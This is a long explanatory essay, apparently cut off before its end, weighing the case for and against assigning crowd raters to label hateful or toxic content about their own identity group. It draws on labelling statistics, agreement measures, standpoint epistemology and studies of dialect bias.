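# Matching crowd raters to content about their own identity group: the case for and against

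## How crowd labelling works and what identity matching changes

Crowd labelling means paying many people, usually through an online platform, to sort text, images or chatbot conversations into categories. Developers use the labels to train and test AI systems. People disagree a good deal about what is "hateful" or "toxic", and some of the disagreement may come from their identities. For example, a Muslim and a non-Muslim can interpret the same remark about headscarves differently.

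One response is identity matching. A company or research team works out which identity group an item (a single post, comment or dialogue) attacks or is about, then pays raters who say they belong to that group to label it. Supporters think these raters know the material better and have a stronger claim to decide the label. Critics think a person's identity is a poor guide to what they will see in a text. They also object that matching sends the worst abuse to the people it targets and makes them disclose private facts to get the work. Much of this argument depends on the details of how labels are produced.

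### From item to gold label

Crowd labelling starts with choosing the items to label. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that 73 used keyword or hashtag searches to collect items. Others used comments on pages likely to attract abuse, or posts by particular prominent users. A keyword search catches slurs but misses much insinuation, which is probably where readers differ most.

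Next the team writes guidelines that tell raters what counts as hateful and which answers they may give, which can be yes or no, a list of types, or a score from 1 to 5. A few raters then label each item separately. According to course slides from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026), raters may be crowd workers, graduate students, or specialists such as doctors and lawyers, and large language models now do some of the labelling too. Among datasets that drew a few raters for each item from a larger pool, Wang and colleagues found that most used two per item and some used as many as five.

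Aggregation then combines the raters' answers into one gold label, which is treated as correct from then on. A classifier (a program that sorts new text) learns to reproduce the gold labels, and the developer scores it by how often it matches gold labels held back from training. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes the single gold label as the dominant practice in language research, but one that a growing number of researchers dispute.

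A minority opinion usually disappears when raters' labels are combined. Of the 135 datasets in the survey, 48 use a simple majority vote. Another 27 teams brought in extra raters to settle disagreements, eight held meetings to settle them, and nine discarded the disputed items. Under majority rule, if two of five raters see a threat in a comment and three do not, the classifier is trained on the comment as harmless, with no record of the disagreement. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) explains that Perspective, a toxicity classifier that Google offers to other developers, is trained on the share of raters who find a comment toxic rather than on the majority's verdict. If three in ten find it toxic, its label is 0.3. This method still counts dissenters only as a fraction of the raters, regardless of who they are.

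### Four ways to staff a task

By default, raters form a random pool, and whoever is available and passes the quality checks gets the next item. A team that wants a wider range of people can balance the pool for diversity by setting quotas for women, Black people, Muslims and other groups, while still handing out items at random. The term "specialised rater pool" comes from *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) and means a pool of people recruited for one self-described identity. Such a pool typically labels a whole dataset, including items that have nothing to do with the group. Item-by-item matching routes each item separately, so that a post about Jews goes to Jewish raters and a post about Mexicans goes to Mexican raters.

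Simple arithmetic shows how much these designs differ. Suppose five raters label each item and the majority decides the label. Raters are in-group if they belong to the group that the item attacks or is about (its target group), and out-group otherwise.

| How the five raters come to the item | Chance of at least one in-group rater | Chance of an in-group majority |
|---|---|---|
| Random pool, target group is half of it | 97% | 50% |
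| Random pool, target group is 13.4% of it | 51% | 2% |
| Random pool, target group is 4.5% of it | 21% | 0.1% |
| Balanced pool of eight equal, separate groups | 49% | 2% |
| Specialised pool drawn from the target group | 100% | 100% |
| Item-by-item matching, all five in-group | 100% | 100% |

Goyal and colleagues used 13.4% and 4.5% as the shares of African Americans and LGBTQ people in the US population. Crowd platforms do not mirror the population, so the rows are only illustrative. Matching changes little about who rates content about women, since a random pool already includes plenty of them, but it changes almost entirely who rates content about a small minority. Balancing the pool is a weak substitute for matching, because a pool can look diverse while half the items about a given group never reach one of its members.

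### The steps of matching

Researchers have used matching mainly for toxicity datasets and for testing chatbots. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind applied it to dialogues in which testers had tried to draw out hateful or stereotyping replies. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is a fairly pure example of matching in a toxicity dataset. It contains about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women.

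Matching raters to posts requires first identifying the group each post targets. This was easy in the study because its posts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities, each labelled with a group. Text from real platforms has no such label, so a person or another classifier has to guess the target, and a wrong guess sends the item to the wrong raters. One of the study's own examples, a sentence about keeping "them" from coming here, names no group, and the reader knows it concerns Asians only because ToxiGen labels it that way. Some items also target two groups at once, or mention a group without attacking it.

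The next step is to select raters. Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 people through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, and required them to live in the United States and be fluent in English. Raters report their own group membership, usually by answering a platform's screening questions. The wording of those questions matters because "Black" and "African American" do not cover the same people. How a study treats people who belong to more than one group also matters.

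Each post then went to six raters, three from the target group and three from outside it. The out-group ratings were for comparison. An ordinary matched dataset could omit them and cost half as much, but then nobody could tell whether matching had changed any labels.

Matched raters still disagree, so a team needs a rule for handling disagreement. Suvarna and colleagues treated the in-group score as gold and counted anything above 3 on a five-point scale as toxic. In the chatbot tests, two matched raters judged each dialogue on a four-point scale. If their scores differed by two or more points, a third matched rater read their reasons and gave another judgement. Both methods give developers a verdict they can use. Matching therefore keeps the gold label but changes who supplies it. In *ModelCitizens*, three people supply it on behalf of a whole group.

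### Measuring agreement

How much do raters agree? The plain percentage is misleading, because people who answer at random agree quite often. If half of all items are toxic, two raters tossing coins will give the same answer half the time. Researchers therefore use measures that subtract luck, and the one that recurs most in this literature is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

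α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

where D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed among the raters and D<sub>e</sub> the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. A value below 0 means that raters disagree more than chance predicts.

An alpha of 0.3 therefore means that 70% of the disagreement expected by chance remains, and an alpha of 0.8 means that 20% remains. If half the items are toxic, two raters would differ on about 35 items in every hundred at 0.3 and about 10 at 0.8. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff’s Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff as saying that alpha is customarily required to be at least 0.8, with 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions.

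Toxicity labels fall far short of that. In *ModelCitizens*, alpha ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, levels that Suvarna and colleagues call moderate and comparable with earlier work on toxic language. How worrying these figures are depends on what the raters were asked to do.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of guidelines in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Prescriptive guidelines require raters to apply somebody else's rule, whatever they think of it. A social media company wants this when it trains a classifier to enforce its policy. Such rules can be very long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Descriptive guidelines have raters give their own opinions, much as in a survey.

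To show the contrast, the researchers gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 raters. One group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, which like alpha corrects for chance, was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance, looked higher at 74%, 94% and 73%. The experiment was small, but the gap between the detailed guidelines and the personal question is too large to attribute to luck.

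The control group is the most relevant one to the question of matching. On this evidence, a team that gives its raters a one-sentence definition is collecting their opinions, though it may believe it has given them a rule. Who the raters are therefore matters a great deal.

Bhandari concludes that a team gains from recruiting people with an insider's perspective if it wants a range of views and leaves the meaning of hate partly to the raters. If it has a precise codebook, it can hire anyone careful enough to follow it. This seems broadly right, but no codebook foresees every post, and raters must use their own judgement on the cases it misses, which tend to include veiled abuse. The chatbot tests at Google DeepMind looked prescriptive, since raters had to say whether a reply broke a rule in the company's safety policy, but they still had plenty to decide about what counts as a "discriminatory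 stereotype". A codebook also shifts the question of identity from the people who apply the rules to the people who write them. Röttger and colleagues warn that the writers may disregard minority beliefs if they leave marginalised people out of the process.

*ModelCitizens* fits neither category neatly. Its raters had to say whether a post would be toxic to the target group. In-group raters can answer partly from experience, while out-group raters have to predict how other people would react. Some of the difference between the two sets of labels may therefore come from wrong guesses about others rather than from different personal thresholds for offence.

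The type of guideline also changes what a low alpha means. Under prescriptive guidelines, an alpha of 0.3 indicates a problem, because either the raters misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear. Under descriptive guidelines, it may reflect differing views or careless work, and alpha alone is not enough to distinguish them. Because disagreement can reflect differing views, Röttger and colleagues think it self-defeating to collect opinions and then reduce them to a single label. Matched datasets with an in-group gold label do this separately for each group.

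### What developers know about their raters

Most existing datasets cannot help settle whether matching matters, because their creators did not record who labelled them. Wang and colleagues found no information on rater demographics for 78 of their 135 datasets (58%). Among the rest, age and gender were the most common details, each available for 33 datasets. Sexual orientation was recorded for six, and raters' earlier experience with the subject matter, social media or online abuse for seven. Without such records, a researcher who doubts a label on a post about gay men cannot check whether any gay man labelled it.

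The people who commission labels are partly aware of the problem. Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, interviewed 16 AI and machine learning practitioners and surveyed another 44. Their respondents described rater diversity with some subtlety but rarely designed their data collection around it, partly because they tended to conflate diversity with bias and to see it as variability to be corrected. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 at seven leading venues and similarly complain that the field treats human disagreement as technical noise.

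Practitioners also told Kapania and colleagues that they knew little about how raters were hired and found it hard to say what taking diversity into account would mean in a given task. Matching requires a team to name the identities that matter for each item and find out which of its raters have them.

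## The case for matching: members of the group know more and have the better claim to decide

Supporters think matching is worth the effort for three reasons, which they tend not to separate. Members of a group may know things about abuse of that group that outsiders miss. They may also have a right to decide what counts as abuse of them, regardless of what they know. In either case, a random pool of raters will usually outvote them. Weidinger and colleagues, who ran the chatbot tests at Google DeepMind, make the first two claims almost together. They call lived experience, or what a person knows from having been through something, "a relevant form of expertise", and add that affected communities "offer a more legitimate signal". Goyal and colleagues similarly describe the likely targets of abuse as "best equipped to label the data" and want them to "determine the ground truth".

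These claims are worth separating, because evidence about accuracy can sink the claim about knowledge and leaves the claim about rights untouched.

### What insiders recognise

Outsiders can spot a common slur but have more trouble with coded references, dialect, and stereotypes that sound like praise. "All Asians love kung fu movies", a statement in *ModelCitizens*, sounds friendly, and someone who has never heard it as a taunt may see no harm in it. Suvarna and colleagues use the term "missed harm" for cases where out-group raters overlook harm that in-group raters see. The opposite error, "amplified harm", occurs when out-group raters object to something that in-group raters consider benign. Reclaimed words such as "queer" can lead to this error, since members of a group may use them affectionately.

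The most vivid evidence for insider knowledge comes from Chicago. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) compared how two local experts and two social work students labelled the same 1,851 tweets, all containing images, for aggression, loss and substance use. The tweets came from 173 users in the wider network of a teenage gang member who had died in 2014, and the researchers hoped to build a system that could detect pathways to violence. A violence prevention organisation picked the experts, both African American and in their twenties, for their knowledge of local language and gang activity. The researchers gave the experts no definitions of the three labels because they wanted to learn the definitions from them. The students, one African American and one White, trained in five steps, which included a week of observing users' Twitter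 profiles and 100 practice posts.

The experts saw things that the students had little chance of seeing. One recognised a handmade card as a type that prisoners make, and labelled the photo as loss. Both experts recognised the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. They could also distinguish "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which signals affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which signals disrespect. Hand gestures appeared in 572 of the tweets, but neither student was significantly more likely to see aggression when a gesture was present. Patton and colleagues point out that adding more non-expert raters would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant.

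The experts and students mostly agreed about loss and substance use but differed a lot over aggression. The experts labelled 13.4% and 20.3% of tweets as aggressive, while the students labelled 2.9% and 4.8%. In about 95% of the disagreements over aggression, only the experts saw it. When the two groups disagreed about substance use in a photo that showed a joint, the label nearly always came from the students.

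A sceptic could accept these findings but doubt that they support matching by identity. One of the students was African American like the experts, yet neither came near the experts' rates for aggression. The experts' advantage apparently came from the neighbourhood and, for one of them, from outreach work, so a screening question about race would not have found them. An earlier paper from the same project, *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (2018), rejects ordinary crowd work for this material because of the local context and the privacy risks to users. People who lived in Chicago neighbourhoods with high rates of violence reviewed its final labels.

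It is also unclear how much of the gap came from differences in knowledge. Nobody had an independent record of which tweets were truly aggressive. The experts disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of tweets, and they said in interviews that they had sometimes chosen the wrong label by accident. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have labelled more tweets as aggressive to keep their community safe, since a threat they missed could lead to the death of someone they knew, while a student who missed it would suffer only a minor inconvenience. The students may have labelled fewer tweets as aggressive to avoid stereotyping Black communities. If so, the two groups disagreed partly because they wanted to avoid different mistakes, and more information would not have resolved that part of the disagreement.

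### When the trouble is dialect

The best-known numbers on what outsiders get wrong come from Sap, Card and colleagues' study of African American English, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). The dialect is common among African Americans, though many do not use it in every context or at all. At the time, the toxicity classifier Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

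The researchers traced the problem to crowd labels. In two widely used Twitter datasets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if its vocabulary resembled African American English. One classifier trained on these labels flagged as offensive 46% of the African American English tweets that raters had not called offensive, compared with 9% for White-aligned English. For the other classifier and the label "abusive", the figures were 26% and 4.5%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in five datasets. These figures come from 2019 classifiers and are weak evidence of current classifiers' error rates.

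Sap and colleagues tested whether giving the existing raters more information would change how they labeled such tweets. They showed crowd workers, three quarters of them White, a sample of 1,351 tweets and asked whether each could offend anyone. With no extra information, 42.5% of the answers about tweets in African American English were "yes". That fell to 33.1% when the task stated the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when it encouraged workers to consider the author's likely race. Context changed many answers without matching raters to the tweets' authors. The researchers caution that some workers may have been trying not to seem prejudiced. Without a comparison against speakers of the dialect, it is hard to tell whether the added information brought raters closer to an insider's reading or only made them more lenient.

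The dialect findings also support matching less than its supporters tend to assume. A tweet about seeing somebody yesterday attacks nobody and concerns no group, so matching would give no reason to send it to a Black rater. A team that wanted to fix this problem through its choice of raters would have to assign items by the author's dialect rather than by the group the content is about.

Expertise about one kind of abuse also doesn't carry over to another. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zeerak Waseem in which amateur raters were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to mislabel posts as racist or sexist. But they also report that a classifier Davidson and colleagues trained on expert labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of White-aligned ones. This is some support for the narrow form of matching, in which each group labels only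 the material about itself.

### Does membership bring a standpoint?

Feminists developed standpoint theory by adapting Marx's thinking about class, long before crowd work existed. Its central claim, which Wylie (2003) calls an "inversion thesis" in *Why Standpoint Matters*, is that people whom a society marginalises may know different things from those at the top, or know some things better, because of what they typically experience and how they understand it.

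Wylie's main example is Blanche, the heroine of a Barbara Neely mystery novel, who does domestic work for a rich white family. Her employers talk in front of her as if she weren't there, so she hears things outsiders never would. Her living depends on judging their characters correctly, so she gets a lot of practice. She can also check her guesses with other Black people who know the white families in the area. She solves the murder because she has better evidence and more reason to pay attention. Similarly, a Muslim rater who has heard many remarks about headscarves may have learned which ones come from curiosity and which from hostility.

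According to Wylie, standpoint theorists agree that no viable version of the theory may assume that a group has an essence or that its members automatically know more. For example, workers in a border factory know well how managers get more work out of them, but they may lack the information to understand why the company moved the factory there. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, adds that the assumption of automatic knowledge cannot explain why some marginalised people seem to sincerely accept the ideology that oppresses them. A woman who believes that women belong at home would still pass a screening question about gender.

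Hartsock, one of standpoint theory's founders, thought that membership was not enough, because the victims of an economic system have to organise politically before they can see its wrongs clearly. Many later theorists agree that people achieve a standpoint by struggling against the dominant way of thinking. On this view, everyone has a social location, meaning a position in society that shapes what they know, but only some people have a standpoint. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, instead asks researchers to start their inquiries from the lives of marginalised people, which doesn't commit them to accepting whatever those people conclude.

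Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, drops the requirement of achievement. Bright worries that academics will recognise a standpoint only in people who already agree with them, and instead defends deferring to the simple majority view of the marginalised group, partly on the basis of Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem applies to a yes-or-no question on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters err independently. A majority is then more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

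This is the closest philosophical match to an in-group gold label, but the numbers make it hard to use in support of one. Bright imagines a vote of everyone in the group whom the question affects, whereas *ModelCitizens* has three in-group raters per post, and three voters are barely more reliable than one. The theorem also works in reverse. If coded language in a post misleads most voters, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of 101 people will be wrong about 98% of the time.

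Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, objects that a tally of a group's beliefs leaves out the critical part of standpoint theory, the analysis of how social structures produced those beliefs. Milanovich also warns that identity categories only approximate social locations. For example, night-shift workers in Seattle and Kansas City share a social location that standard demographic forms don't record.

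The dispute affects how a company should recruit raters. It should look for activists and outreach workers if people have to achieve a standpoint, but it can use a platform's screening filter if membership is enough. Goyal and colleagues considered the first option but settled for crowd workers' identities and lived experience as a "proxy for expertise", because trained experts are expensive and hard to find. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, separates the claim that marginalised social locations confer some advantages from the stronger claim that they produce the more accurate knowledge others expect from a standpoint. Matching probably needs only the weaker claim. Even then, Wylie treats it as an open question which features of a person's location matter for a given inquiry, so a team would need to check that it had picked the right ones.

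### The right to decide

If out-group raters could be trained to predict every in-group label, group members' knowledge would no longer be a reason for matching, because matching wouldn't change any labels. Many supporters would still object to outsiders setting the standard for abuse that they never have to endure. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows far more about it, because it is the patient's body. Similarly, the argument that group members should have authority over the labels doesn't assume that they are more accurate.

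*Epistemic Solidarity and Deference* (2024), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, quotes a general version of the claim that group members should decide. An autism advocate told the researcher Michael Orsini that anyone who acts on behalf of a population has "an obligation to defer to the leadership" of the people directly affected. *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power*, a philosophy paper, makes a case for "standpoint epistocracy", or rule by those who know most. The knowledge that counts here is the understanding of oppression that comes with a disadvantaged position. Power granted for that knowledge would disappear if the group turned out to lack it, while authority based on bearing the harm would remain.

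In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna and colleagues find that in-group and out-group raters often disagree, and on that basis advocate "ingroup annotations as the gold standard for toxicity detection". Disagreement alone cannot show which side is right. The recommendation also requires assuming either that in-group raters know better or that the decision is theirs. If the decision is theirs, their labels are correct more or less by definition, and no experiment on accuracy could count for or against them.

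But a post's label also affects people other than the post's target. If a classifier removes a harmless post, it harms the person who wrote it, who may belong to the same group as the supposed target. In a New York case that Patton and colleagues cite, police arrested more than 100 young Black men after a misreading of gestures in Facebook posts, and some of the men had no part in the crime. Their neighbours had an interest both in being protected from violence and in not having their sons arrested over a photograph. The principle that those who bear the harm should decide gives no guidance on how to weigh these two interests.

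Matching also raises the question of who speaks for the group. *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* (Berkowitz, 2020) discusses the academic philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's unease when people in elite settings expect him to speak for poor Black people. He thinks this does more to maintain elitism than to change anything. Raters on Prolific are in a different position from professors, but their group didn't choose them either. Unlike the patient who refuses an operation on his own body, three matched raters decide for millions of people who may disagree with them.

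If the argument succeeds, it seems to justify more than matching. The autism advocate also talked about consulting communities before setting policy. Matched raters in the Google DeepMind tests applied a safety policy that the company had already written, and they could decide only how its wording applied to a particular dialogue. A group with a real right to set the standard would presumably want to help write the guidelines, and perhaps to help decide whether to build the classifier at all.

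### Outvoted by default

Whatever in-group raters know or deserve, their answers rarely survive a majority vote in a random pool. In the earlier example of a pool that is 13.4% African American, all five raters are out-group for 49% of items about African Americans (0.866<sup>5</sup>). An in-group majority needs three, four or five in-group raters, and those chances add up to very little:

10(0.134)<sup>3</sup>(0.866)<sup>2</sup> + 5(0.134)<sup>4</sup>(0.866) + (0.134)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.019

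That is just under 2%. The remaining 49% of items get one or two in-group raters, whom the others can outvote.

Hiring more raters would leave fewer items without an in-group rater, but it would also make in-group majorities rarer. With 25 raters per item, only about 3% of items would have no in-group rater, but roughly five in a million would have an in-group majority. Training on the share of raters who call a post toxic, as Perspective does, would not help much, because if every in-group rater found a post toxic and nobody else did, its label would average 0.13.

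Groups rarely divide this sharply. The next table uses the same pool to show how often a majority of five raters would label a post toxic when the differences are smaller.

| In-group raters who find the post toxic | Out-group raters who find it toxic | Toxic label from five random raters | Toxic label from five in-group raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 26% | 94% |
| 60% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
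| 60% | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | 80% | 88% | 16% |

The top row is a case of missed harm, such as a coded insult, and the bottom row is a case of amplified harm, such as a reclaimed word. In both, the random pool gives nearly the same answer as out-group raters alone would. Weidinger and colleagues warn about this problem when they write that majority voting "risks overlooking minority judgments rooted in marginalised experiences".

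As the third row shows, a random pool does not disadvantage the minority if the groups see a post alike. Random pools also outvote left-handed people, and nobody minds, because there is no reason to think that left-handed people know more about hateful posts or have a special right to judge them. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't justify matching, but it shows how much a random pool would lose if the groups did differ and one of the other arguments were sound.

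It also doesn't show that matching is the only remedy, because a developer could give in-group votes more weight or store them separately. Patton and colleagues found a way to use scarce insiders sparingly, by training a simple model to predict which tweets the experts and students would label differently. After only 50 tweets, using what the images showed, the model scored about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, against a baseline of about 0.25. It learned the disagreements of just four people, but a team with a better version could send insiders the tweets on which they were likely to differ and give the rest to other raters.

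## The case against matching: identity is a poor and risky stand-in for perspective

Critics of matching mostly accept that some people are better than others at recognizing abuse. They doubt that a company can identify those people by asking raters to tick a box marked "Asian" or "LGBTQ", and they worry about what happens when a company acts as if it can. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

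### From the group to the person

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from the group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, take an example from research on dialect. White raters may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how groups rate text, similarly cautions against using an average for people over 50 to infer how a particular older person reads.

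An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose people score a post's toxicity from 0 to 100. Out-group raters average 50 and in-group raters average 58, and each group's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20. A study with a few hundred raters would very probably find that in-group raters consider the post more toxic on average. Yet the two curves overlap by 84%, and about a third of in-group raters score the post lower than the average out-group rater does. In a study with equal numbers from each group, group membership would account for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

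The next table shows how often in-group raters would give the higher average score, depending on the gap and on how many people from each group score the post.

| Gap between group averages | Overlap of the two curves | One rater from each group | Three from each | 25 from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 92% | 56% | 60% | 76% |
| 8 points | 84% | 61% | 69% | 92% |
| 16 points | 69% | 71% | 84% | 99.8% |

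The objection is very strong against a single matched rater and weak against a panel of 25. Actual matched datasets fall at the end of the table where matching works least well, since *ModelCitizens* used three in-group raters per post and the Google DeepMind tests usually used two. With an 8-point gap, three in-group raters would score the post lower than three out-group raters 31% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

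Critics less often mention a second inference, from a whole dataset to a single post. An overall gap is weak evidence about any one post, because women might score a set of sexist posts higher than men do overall and still score some of those posts lower. A team that matches every item because of an overall gap is guessing both that the rater shares the group's tendency and that the gap holds for that post.

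Orlikowski and colleagues also tested whether group membership helps to predict individual labels. They trained a model on about 112,000 toxicity labels from 5,002 raters, with a separate component for each rater, and then added components for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. These did not significantly improve the model's predictions and did no better than randomly assigned groups. This was a hard test for group membership, however, because the model had already learned from each rater's own labels, which a team recruiting new raters would not have. The comments could also be about any topic, and the researchers expect group information to help more when the content concerns the raters' own groups.

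Critics of matching also concede that group attributes can serve as base rates, or starting estimates for people about whom nothing else is known. Using an average this way isn't a fallacy unless a team treats the estimate as fact, for instance by recording whatever three matched raters say as the correct answer.

### Who draws the categories

Matching requires a list of groups, and whoever pays for the labels writes the list. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a critical history of labelling work, argues that this gives the customer the authority to define what the categories mean. It also argues that technologists tend to fall back on "state categories", the race and gender boxes on censuses, identity cards and hospital forms. These categories leave out whatever their creators didn't need.

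Identity categories often group people who have little in common. In the United States, "Asian" covers people whose families came from India, Korea and the Philippines, who may not recognise slurs aimed at each other's communities. If the category is "LGBTQ", a gay man counts as in-group for a post about trans women. Categories can also overlap. *ModelCitizens* lists Latino and Mexican people as separate groups, although many people belong to both.

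The habit of reducing identity to demographics extends well beyond toxicity labelling. In *Rethinking Identity in Natural Language Processing*, Muti, Bassignana and Nozza reviewed 202 language-technology papers that deal with identity. The largest share reduced it to fixed demographic attributes, ranging from race and religion to astrological signs. The reviewers distinguish social identity, which comes from belonging to groups, from personal identity, which covers a person's own values, experiences, skills and personality. They call an account of social identity essentialist if it assumes that groups have clear boundaries and that their members are alike.

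Matching need not essentialise people in this sense, because a team can route posts by identity while believing only that group membership makes a good reading more likely. But the dataset doesn't record that belief. If the team stores three Muslim raters' verdict as the gold label, anyone who uses the dataset sees a single Muslim view of the post and no sign of the Muslims who would have disagreed.

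Matching may also change how raters answer. Smart and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea that people take up the categories available to them and act accordingly. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) report in *The Consensus Trap* that raters who fear losing their pay suppress their own views and guess what the customer wants. A woman who knows she got the job because she is a woman could easily conclude that the customer wants her to call the content offensive. This is a guess about matched work, but it would be hard to rule out because the effect would look just like a real difference between groups.

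*Label from Somewhere*, a small study by Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), shows that fixed identity categories only loosely fit the way people read. Thirty crowd workers judged the fairness of two adverts, one for a secretary's job and one for beauty products, and tagged passages with the parts of their identity that had shaped their judgement. One Black woman drew on her gender for the job advert, which she found slightly misogynistic, and on her ethnicity for the beauty advert, which she thought treated skin that isn't white as inferior. Another Black woman said the beauty advert's promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. A third worker tagged her comment only as "gender", although she was worried about people too poor to buy luxury products as well as about gender norms.

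The study had thirty people read two deliberately provocative texts, so it can't show how common such differences are. But it does show a practical difficulty with matching raters item by item. A team would have to decide whether the beauty advert was about women or about Black people before hearing from any raters, and the first woman's answers suggest that even she wouldn't have known in advance which part of her identity would matter.

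The team could create finer categories, such as Black women, but it would soon run out of raters. If 13.4% of a pool is Black and 4.5% is LGBTQ, and the two are unrelated, only about 0.6% is both. Researchers also often drop small categories. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities this way while preparing the data. If a team kept dividing its categories, it would eventually be choosing individuals, and group membership would no longer matter.

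Muti and colleagues would rather let people describe themselves. Raters would then not be put in a category they reject, but somebody would still have to decide which descriptions qualify a person to rate which posts.

### A few people speaking for millions

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò recalls a phone conversation with Helen, a freelance journalist. She had dropped a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black, and she offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, "we probably wouldn't have been on the phone together."

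He explains this by tracing how he became a professor. US immigration law favoured skilled workers such as his Nigerian parents. Their advantages helped him get into advanced classes at school, and those classes helped him get into higher education. Each step made people more likely to ask him to speak for the Black poor, while making him less like them. Táíwò calls the result "elite capture", meaning that a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. He does not dispute the basic claims of standpoint theory, but he objects to deference, the habit of giving authority to whoever in the room fits the category, regardless of what they know or have lived through.

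Crowd work recruits people who are nothing like professors, but its platforms also select who takes part. Táíwò points out that 44% of the world's population had no internet access when he wrote. According to Munir and colleagues, about 60% of potential raters in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most labelling tasks are unusable. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that even within the United States, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk are disproportionately white and young. Researchers who recruit Muslim raters through such a platform will hear mainly from Muslims with a computer, spare hours and a record of approved work.

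Directly recruiting experienced people narrows the selection in a different way. *The Uli Dataset* (2023), which covers online gender-based violence, relied on 16 raters, six for Hindi and five each for English and Tamil. Most were active in gender and sexuality research and activism in India, and a majority came from cities such as Delhi and Chennai. Few of the hundreds of millions of Hindi speakers are urban activists. But the project described its raters' backgrounds and named all but one of them as co-authors, so readers can judge whose views the labels represent, which they can't do with anonymous raters on Prolific.

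Three people wouldn't reliably represent their group even if they were chosen at random. If 60% of the group held one view, most of the three would hold the opposite view 35% of the time.

Political theorists have argued for decades over a similar question, whether disadvantaged groups should be represented by their own members. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, gives a conditional yes. Shared identity helps most when a group distrusts outsiders, or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning not yet worked into settled positions. A new insult seems a fair parallel, since no codebook covers it yet. But on Mansbridge's account, shared identity helps because such representatives communicate better with their group and bring its experience into deliberation. Raters usually answer alone, without discussion. The Google DeepMind tests came slightly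 closer to deliberation when a third rater read the first two raters' reasons.

*Preferable descriptive representatives* adds that some members of a group represent it better than others, so those who choose representatives need criteria for doing it well. A platform's screening question checks only whether a rater belongs to the group.

How much the spokesperson problem matters depends on why the team wanted in-group raters. If it wanted their knowledge, they don't have to be typical of the group. Someone who recognises a coded insult can point it out even if she is richer and better educated than most of her group. The problem is much more serious if the team wanted them because it thinks the group has a right to decide, since the group never chose these raters. A company would make this worse by announcing that it had consulted "the Muslim community" when it had paid three people for a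 few minutes' work.

### Members who lack the knowledge or the sympathy

In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) treat lived experience as a form of expertise, much like a doctor's training. They also warn that such experience does "not always fall along demographic lines", citing the feminist and antiracist activists in Waseem's study and the local experts in Chicago.

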